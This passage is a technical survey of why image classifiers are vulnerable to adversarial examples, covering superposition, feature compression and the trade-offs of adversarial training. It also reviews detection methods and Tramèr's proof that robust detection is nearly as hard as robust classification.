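Suppose that a layer has 20 units, so its output is a point in 20 dimensions, and that the network uses it to store 100 features. Each feature has a direction f_i of length 1 in this space, and the layer's output is the sum of the directions, each multiplied by the strength a_i of its feature. To read off feature j, the next layer measures how far the output extends along f_j:

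reading = a_j + sum over all other features i of a_i × (f_i · f_j).

The product f_i · f_j measures the overlap between two directions. It is zero if they are perpendicular, but in 20 dimensions at most 20 directions can all be perpendicular to one another. With 100 features, the typical overlap is at least √((100/20 − 1)/99) ≈ 0.2. Every active feature therefore slightly disturbs the readings of the others, which researchers call interference.

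This rarely matters in normal images, because few features are active at once. Suppose the next layer subtracts 0.5 from the reading for "whiskers" and treats anything below zero as zero. A picture of a dog activates two other features at full strength, and each overlaps with "whiskers" by 0.2. The reading is 0.4, so the network correctly detects no whiskers.

Now suppose that 50 of the other features overlap with "whiskers" by +0.2 and that the attacker raises each of them by 0.1. Each adds 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02, so together they add 1.0. From the attack alone, the next layer gets 1.0 − 0.5 = 0.5, the same as if the picture showed whiskers at full strength. The attacker does not change the whiskers feature itself, and the L2 length of the change is √50 × 0.1 ≈ 0.71, less than the 1 needed to switch that feature on directly. The arithmetic is the same as for small changes to the pixels of a linear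 classifier, except that the weights here are overlaps between features.

The attacker can repeat this at every layer, since false readings in one layer become inputs to the next. The 50 features don't have to be related to whiskers, so the perturbation would look like noise.

### Tests of superposition

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested the idea in both directions with toy networks. Each network is trained to compress 100 features into 20 hidden units and reconstruct them. Gorton and Lewis know the features in advance, so they can measure superposition exactly. They add up the squared lengths of all the feature directions and divide by the number of hidden units. A result above 1 means the network stores more features than it has dimensions.

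Gorton and Lewis first varied the amount of superposition. Networks store more features when each one is rarely active, because interference is then less likely to cause errors. They therefore trained 30 networks on data in which each feature was active between 100% and 10% of the time, and attacked them with perturbations of 10% of the average input length. Vulnerability rose with superposition, except for one dip where the network arranges its features in pairs that point in opposite directions. The data also differed between networks, which makes the effect of superposition harder to isolate, though Gorton and Lewis expect this to hide some of the effect.

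In the reverse experiment, which changed robustness, adversarial training reduced the number of features the networks stored per dimension for the same kind of data. It also roughly halved the average interference in the pair of networks examined in detail. Many of the robust networks resisted attacks better than their amount of superposition would predict, so the arrangement of the features seems to matter as well as their number.

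Nobody has a way to set the amount of superposition in a real image classifier, so Gorton and Lewis could only test whether changing a classifier's robustness affects its superposition, not the reverse. They compared four versions of ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet, one with ordinary training and three with adversarial training at L2 budgets of 1, 3 and 5.

They also had to measure superposition indirectly, because the true features of a real network are unknown. They trained sparse autoencoders, which try to reconstruct a layer's output from a small number of learned features. More superposition should make this harder. With the same number of active features allowed, reconstruction was consistently better for more robust networks. A many-step attack also raised the average number of active features in the last group of layers from 126 to 351, as expected if attacks work through many features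 at once. A one-step attack raised it only to 128.

Gorton and Lewis could think of no reason for the better reconstruction other than less interference between features. But a robust network's outputs would also be easier to reconstruct if they varied mainly in a few directions, even if its features interfered just as much. The result also fits Ilyas and colleagues' account, since a network that no longer uses non-robust features has fewer features to store. The experiment shows that adversarial training changes how networks represent images, but not that superposition makes real networks vulnerable.

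Interference can explain why adversarial examples transfer between networks only if those networks arrange their features in similar ways. Otherwise, a perturbation whose effects add up in one network would cancel out in another. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) argues that networks with similar training arrange their features similarly, and reports that the arrangement predicts which perturbations will work. Its most controlled tests use artificial data, where the amount of superposition is known.

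### Feature compression

A related explanation is that networks use too little of each feature. Gao, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Feature compression is the root cause of adversarial fragility*, compare a network with an ideal classifier that gives each input the label of the nearest example. To fool the ideal classifier, an attacker has to move an input at least halfway to the nearest example of another class. A network, however, may respond to only one component of the difference between the input and that example, in which case the attacker needs to change only that component.

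If the network's gradient makes an angle θ with the line between the two examples, and its length is about the same everywhere, then

length of the attack ≈ |cos θ| × distance between the examples

is enough to change the network's scores as much as moving from one example to the other would. With an angle of 84°, this is about a tenth of the distance. The same cosine appears in Tanay and Griffin's formula for a tilted boundary. The difference lies in the cause, since Gao and colleagues expect a large angle even without overfitting.

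The first theorem concerns d random points in d dimensions, each in its own class, and a linear network that scores every point 1 for its own class and 0 for the others. The network must therefore respond to the part of each point that the other points do not share, which is very short. With d = 3,072, the ideal classifier resists any change shorter than about 39, but a change of a few units fools the network however large d is. Small trained networks behaved much as the theory predicts. In 12 dimensions, non-linear networks were about a third as robust as the ideal classifier.

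The theorem is about random points with arbitrary classes, which are very different from photographs, so it does not establish that compression is "the root cause". If a non-robust feature is a compressed part of a robust one, a robust classifier still needs it, and on this point the account agrees with Springer and colleagues.

### What each account predicts about defences

If networks are vulnerable because they use non-robust features, a defence has to make them give up information that really does help on normal images. One would then expect defended networks to lose clean accuracy, as they do. Ilyas and colleagues worked out how this happens for two classes with normally distributed inputs. An ordinary classifier trusts a direction more if the inputs vary little along it. Adversarial training still learns the correct class averages, but replaces each variance s with a larger one:

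s/2 + 1/λ + √(s/λ + s²/4),

where λ falls as the attacker's budget grows. Suppose that the classes differ equally in two directions, with variances of 1 and 0.01. The ordinary classifier gives the second direction 100 times as much weight as the first. With λ = 10, adversarial training raises the variances to about 1.19 and 0.137, and the ratio of the weights falls to about 9. The classifier resists small changes along the second direction better, but makes less use of a direction that separates the classes very well.

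The loss of accuracy need not be permanent. Ilyas and colleagues describe data for which a perfectly accurate and robust classifier exists, although ordinary training finds a non-robust one. They expect robust training to need more examples because it discards part of the information in each image. This fits what Schmidt and colleagues found. Bugs, by contrast, should be fixable with little loss of accuracy. The gains from sharpness-aware minimisation are consistent with this, but they appear only for perturbations far smaller than the usual limit.

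If superposition is the main cause, a network of a given size has to store fewer features to reduce the interference between them. Gorton and Lewis consider this trade-off unavoidable. A larger network could in principle keep all its features with less interference. Adversarial training works better in wider networks, which fits this prediction. However, a shortage of capacity does not explain why networks that fit their training set robustly, like Prach and Lampert's, still fail on new images. In Paiton and colleagues' undefended networks, greater size also did not move the boundaries much further from the images. Perhaps ordinary training uses the extra capacity to store more features instead of reducing interference.

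If researchers could reduce interference in a real network without removing any of its features, the network should become robust under the account that blames superposition, but stay vulnerable under the account that the features themselves are fragile.

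## Why adversarial inputs are hard to tell from normal ones

A system that cannot label every adversarial example correctly might still detect such inputs and reject them without giving a label. For instance, a program that reads cheques could pass a suspicious one to a clerk. A detector is a classifier with this option. It fails if it accepts an adversarial example and labels it wrongly, but it is useless if it rejects too many normal images (false alarms).

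There is some reason for hope. Most adversarial examples lie off the data manifold, so something about them ought to look unusual.

### Pixels, distributions and internal activity

By definition, an adversarial image has pixel values close to those of a normal image. A person can't see the change, but a program may be able to detect it. In *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples*, Grosse, Manoharan and colleagues (2017) attacked a malware detector whose inputs are all 0 or 1. The fast gradient sign method adds fractions to these inputs, so a program can detect the attack by checking for values other than 0 and 1.

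Adversarial and normal images can also have similar statistical distributions. A distribution describes how often each kind of image occurs in a large collection, so a single image does not have one.

An adversarial input can resemble a normal one in the network's internal activity, meaning the outputs of its layers. Suppose a network labels an altered image of a cat "dog". Its first layers respond much as they would to any cat, because the pixels have barely changed, while its last layer has to favour "dog". A detector can look in the layers between for activity that is unusual for a dog. But if the perturbation adds real features of dogs, as Ilyas and colleagues argue, the detector may find little that is unusual.

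### Tests on batches of images

Grosse and colleagues compared distributions with a test based on the maximum mean discrepancy. The test searches many functions of an image for the one whose average differs most between two batches, then checks whether the difference is larger than expected by chance. They called an attack confidently detected at a given batch size only if all 200 repetitions of the test found a difference. The table shows the results for MNIST.

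| Digits | Discrepancy from training digits | Batch size for confident detection |
|---|---|---|
| Normal test digits | 0.105 | – |
| One-step attack on a neural network, up to 0.275 per pixel | 0.603 | 50 |
| Attack on about 20 pixels | 0.140 | 100 |
| Attack on a linear classifier, 0.25 per pixel | 0.524 | 10 |
| Attack on a decision tree, about 1 pixel | 0.100 | not detected at 500 |

The test detected most of the attacks, but it responds to any difference in distribution, whether or not an attacker caused it. Mirrored digits had a discrepancy of 0.306, slightly more than the 0.281 for a one-step attack of 0.07 per pixel.

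It also cannot judge a single input. To see why, suppose that some measurement averages 0 for normal images and 0.5 for adversarial ones, with a standard deviation of 1 for both. If we allow 5% false alarms, the average over a batch detects the following share of attacks:

| Images in the batch | Adversarial batches detected |
|---|---|
| 1 | 13% |
| 10 | 47% |
| 50 | 97% |

The two distributions clearly differ, but most individual values could have come from either.

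Grosse and colleagues trained networks with an extra class for adversarial examples, so that the networks could judge inputs one at a time. On MNIST, these networks detected more than 99% of one-step attacks and about 84% of attacks that changed only a few pixels. The researchers later added a note that attacks based on slower optimisation defeat the method.

Whether a test finds a difference also depends on which functions it uses. Earlier work had reported that the same kind of test failed to separate normal from adversarial data. In *Maximum Mean Discrepancy Test is Aware of Adversarial Attacks*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2020) replaced the standard functions with ones based on a neural network, made two further corrections, and found that the distributions do differ.

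More recent tests need fewer images. *USAD* (Zhou, Tian and colleagues, 2026) applied the older test to a classifier's internal features, where it detected 91% of adversarial batches of 100 images, 78% of batches of 50 and 59% of batches of 20. The paper's own test compares how widely the features spread and how they respond to added noise. With ten images per batch and a perturbation budget of 4/255, it detected nearly every adversarial batch. This could make it a useful alarm for a system under sustained attack, though harmless changes in the images can also set it off. An attacker who needs only one success can still hide a single altered image among many normal ones.

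Adversarial inputs may also differ statistically from normal ones in a way that is impossible to detect in practice. Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss (2025), in *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?*, construct an example from public-key encryption, in which anyone can encrypt a message but only the owner of a secret key can read it. Each normal input contains a visible bit and an encrypted copy of it, and the correct label is the encrypted bit. A classifier can label normal inputs correctly by returning the visible bit. An attacker chooses the two bits independently at random, so the classifier is wrong half the time. The bits always agree in normal inputs and often disagree in the attacker's, but noticing this would require breaking the encryption. Photographs contain no encrypted bits, so the example shows only that a large statistical difference does not guarantee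 a workable detector.

### Stability under noise and masking

Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019), in *The Odds are Odd*, looked for signs of attack in single images by measuring how a network's scores changed when they added noise. On CIFAR-10, their test detected 99% of adversarial examples made with projected gradient descent, with a false alarm rate below 1%.

In *Persistent Classification*, Bell, Geyer and colleagues (2024) measured the same kind of instability for several networks and attacks. They made many noisy copies of an image and increased the standard deviation of the noise until fewer than 70% of the copies kept the image's label. They call the largest standard deviation before that point the image's persistence. For an adversarial example, the label used is the network's wrong one.

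| Network | Persistence, normal images | Persistence, adversarial examples |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, one layer, strong weight penalty | 1.92 | 12.22 |
| MNIST, two hidden layers of 200 units | 0.73 | 0.56 |
| MNIST, convolutional, 32 channels | 0.78 | 0.084 |
| ImageNet, AlexNet | 0.0155 | 0.0049 |
| ImageNet, VGG-16 | 0.0146 | 0.0011 |

Adversarial examples were about nine times less persistent than normal images for the convolutional MNIST network and 13 times less for VGG-16 on ImageNet. For the one-layer MNIST network, adversarial digits were more persistent than normal ones, and fooling it took changes about two and a half times as large as for the convolutional network. The MNIST figures are averages over 300 normal and 300 adversarial digits, and the ImageNet figures come from pictures of goldfinches.

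Ford and colleagues' formula for random noise implies that an image at distance a from a flat boundary has a persistence of about 1.9a. Low persistence may therefore mean only that the attack stopped just past the boundary. However, Bell and colleagues also followed a straight line from an image of a goldfinch to its adversarial version, and persistence dropped abruptly where the label changed. Near a flat boundary, persistence would be equally low on both sides. The region with the wrong label therefore seems to be narrow, so noise easily moves an image out of it.

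Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Learning Models Are Vulnerable, But Adversarial Examples Are Even More Vulnerable*, covered parts of each image instead of adding noise. They slid a small square mask across the image and recorded the network's class probabilities p_1, p_2 and so on at each position. They then calculated the entropy,

−(p_1 log₂ p_1 + p_2 log₂ p_2 + …),

and averaged it over all positions. Probabilities of 99% and 1% give an entropy of 0.08, while 60% and 40% give 0.97, so a high average means that covering part of the image often leaves the network unsure.

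The study compared 1,800 CIFAR-10 test images with adversarial examples from nine attacks, 200 from each. Adversarial examples had higher entropy on average, but the difference depended heavily on the attack. The table gives detection results for a 7 × 7 mask. The false-alarm rates are calculated from the study's published figures for equal numbers of normal and adversarial images.

| Attack | Adversarial examples detected | False alarms | Overall accuracy |
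|---|---|---|---|
| Changes to a few pixels (JSMA) | 97% | 5% | 96% |
| Smallest sufficient change (DeepFool) | 95% | 15% | 90% |
| One gradient step | 93% | 22% | 85.5% |
| Projected gradient descent | 75% | 23% | 76% |
| Many steps, no random start (BIM) | 81% | 56% | 62.5% |

Guessing would give an overall accuracy of 50%. Li and colleagues chose the best threshold separately for each attack, which a defender who does not know the attack cannot do. The many-step attacks were the hardest to detect, probably because they keep raising the loss after the label has changed, moving the image further into the wrong class. So the title's claim of greater fragility holds best for the weaker attacks.

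### Attacks that take the detector into account

These studies leave open whether all adversarial examples are unstable or only those that known attacks produce. *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that a detector trained only on examples from projected gradient descent also recognised examples from four other attacks, including AutoAttack. But standard attacks all search for a wrong label without trying to make the image look normal to a detector, which may be why they leave similar traces.

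An attacker can design an adversarial example to evade a detector as well as fool the classifier. *Are Odds Really Odd?* (Hosseini, Kannan and Poovendran, 2019) found that some adversarial examples are nearly as stable under noise as normal images, so instability cannot be a necessary property of adversarial examples. Detectors have generally failed in this way once attackers took them into account. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) repeats a warning from earlier work that a test built for certain adversarial examples should not be expected to work for all of them.

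Detectors that use the network's internal activations have not solved the problem either. In *Learning to Verify*, Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) identified up to 256 activations per class that distinguish real members of the class from adversarial examples aimed at it. They used these patterns to train a second network, the verifier, on difficult attacks. The detector rejects an image if the verifier assigns too low a probability to the original classifier's label.

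On CIFAR-10, the detector refused about 5.5% of normal images. When attackers targeted it directly, about 57% of successful adversarial examples evaded it at an L∞ budget of 8/255. With L2 changes of up to 3.0, six times the usual budget, about 96% evaded it. Four simpler detectors did worse against the L∞ attacks. Most of the protection came from training the verifier against attacks, while the activation patterns mainly improved its accuracy on normal images.

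The verifier learns to give attacked images their original labels, so it is itself an adversarially trained classifier. The detector therefore depends on robust classification, the problem detection was supposed to avoid.

### Turning a detector into a classifier

Tramèr (2022), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that every robust detector contains a robust classifier. A detector is robust on an image x within distance ε if it labels x correctly and, for every input within ε of x, either gives the correct label or refuses. One can turn it into a classifier that never refuses:

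1. Run the detector on the input z. If it accepts z, return its label.
2. If it refuses z, search for any input w within ε/2 of z that it accepts, and return the label of w.
3. If no such input exists, return a random label.

This classifier is robust within ε/2 wherever the detector is robust within ε. Suppose that an attacker moves x to z, a distance of at most ε/2. If the detector accepts z, the label is correct, because z is within ε of x. If it refuses z, the search must succeed, because the detector accepts x itself and x is within ε/2 of z. The search may find some other input w, but by the triangle inequality

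distance(x, w) ≤ distance(x, z) + distance(z, w) ≤ ε/2 + ε/2 = ε.

The detector accepted w, which is within ε of x, so the label of w is also correct.

For example, suppose each picture is a single number. A detector labels inputs up to 0.3 "cat" and inputs from 0.7 "dog", and rejects everything in between. It is robust to changes of up to 0.4 for a cat at 0.2 and a dog at 0.8. If an attacker moves the cat from 0.2 to 0.4, the detector rejects it. The classifier then searches within 0.2 of the moved input for one that the detector accepts. This search covers 0.2 to 0.6, where the only accepted inputs are cats, so the classifier returns "cat". If the attacker could move the cat to 0.5, the search would cover 0.3 to 0.7 and might return either label.

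The same idea is familiar from error-correcting codes, where a code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many.

Tramèr also proved the reverse by turning a classifier that is robust within ε/2 into a detector, which rejects an input if any point within ε/2 of it gets a different label. Suppose an attacker moves x by up to ε and the detector accepts the result. The point halfway between the two is within ε/2 of both. The classifier labels this midpoint correctly because it is robust within ε/2 of x. The accepted input must have the same label as the midpoint, or the detector would have rejected it, so it is also labelled correctly. However, the detector also rejects normal images on which the classifier is not robust.

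### Why the search may be impossibly slow

The classifier in this proof is impractical as a defence because it would have too many inputs to search. Even if each of the 3,072 colour values in a CIFAR-10 picture could only be one of two numbers, there would be about 10⁹²⁵ inputs. Following the detector's gradient would be faster but could miss an accepted input, and no known method avoids this risk for neural networks in general.

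A good detector might therefore exist even if no practical classifier is as robust. Tramèr argues against this possibility on the grounds that nobody knows how to use slow computation to make classifiers more robust. The construction needs no extra training data, and evidence suggests that a lack of data limits robust classifiers more than a lack of computation does. This argument is a judgement about current methods and is not part of the proof. The theorem does not rule out an efficient detector for artificial problems where robust classifiers are known to be computationally hard to learn.

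### Checking published claims

The reduction lets researchers quickly check any claim about a detector by comparing it with the best known classifier at half the budget. Tramèr applied this check to 14 published detectors. Many of the papers gave only separate error rates, so Tramèr subtracted the false alarms, missed attacks and ordinary errors from 100% to get a minimum for the claimed robust accuracy.

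| Dataset and detector's budget | Claimed robust accuracy, counting refusals of attacked images as correct | Best classifier at half the budget |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, L∞ 0.5 (Grosse and colleagues) | at least 98% | 94% |
| MNIST, L2 8.9 | at least 74% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10, L2 2.9 | at least 75% | 30% |
| CIFAR-10, L∞ 8/255 (Roth and colleagues) | at least 66% | 79% |
| ImageNet, L∞ 10/255 | at least 76% | 30% |

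The claims for 12 of the 14 detectors imply a classifier far more robust than the best known. The MNIST claim for L2 changes of up to 8.9 is the least plausible, because that limit exceeds the average distance from a digit to the nearest digit of another class. An attacker could often replace a digit with a real one from another class, which a detector cannot reject without also rejecting normal digits. Most of the papers tested only fixed attacks that were not designed to evade the detector.

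A claim that passes the check may still be false. The claim by Roth and colleagues is one of the two that passed, but Hosseini and colleagues defeated Roth's test.

Certified defences fit the factor of two closely. On CIFAR-10, a leading certified classifier reached 39% at 4/255, and a leading certified detector reached 37% at 8/255. When both budgets were doubled, the figures were 33% and 32%. Being able to refuse an input seems to let a defence handle about twice the budget with similar results.

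### Where the reduction stops

The proof needs a measure of distance that obeys the triangle inequality. The usual way of measuring the size of an adversarial patch (a block of pixels that the attacker may change freely) does not obey it. The reduction also does not cover tests that judge whole batches of inputs, or attackers who may send any input.

Gluch and colleagues studied that broader setting and limited the computing power of both attacker and defender. They proved that every learnable classification task has either a defence or a single attack that fools all defenders with roughly the square root of the attacker's computing power. An earlier version, *A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning* (Gluch and Goldwasser, 2025), reported that detecting attacks and answering correctly despite them are equivalent for classification. For tasks with many valid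 answers, such as generating text, it described a case where attacks can't be detected but the system can still answer correctly.

For small changes to images, the reduction explains why refusing inputs doesn't easily solve the problem, but not why a network has errors so close to normal images. A detector at a given budget faces the same limits as a robust classifier at half that budget, where those limits don't depend on computing power. In Schmidt and colleagues' model, the number of training examples needed grows with the square of the budget, so the option to refuse could reduce that number to about a quarter. This would remove only part of the shortage of training data.
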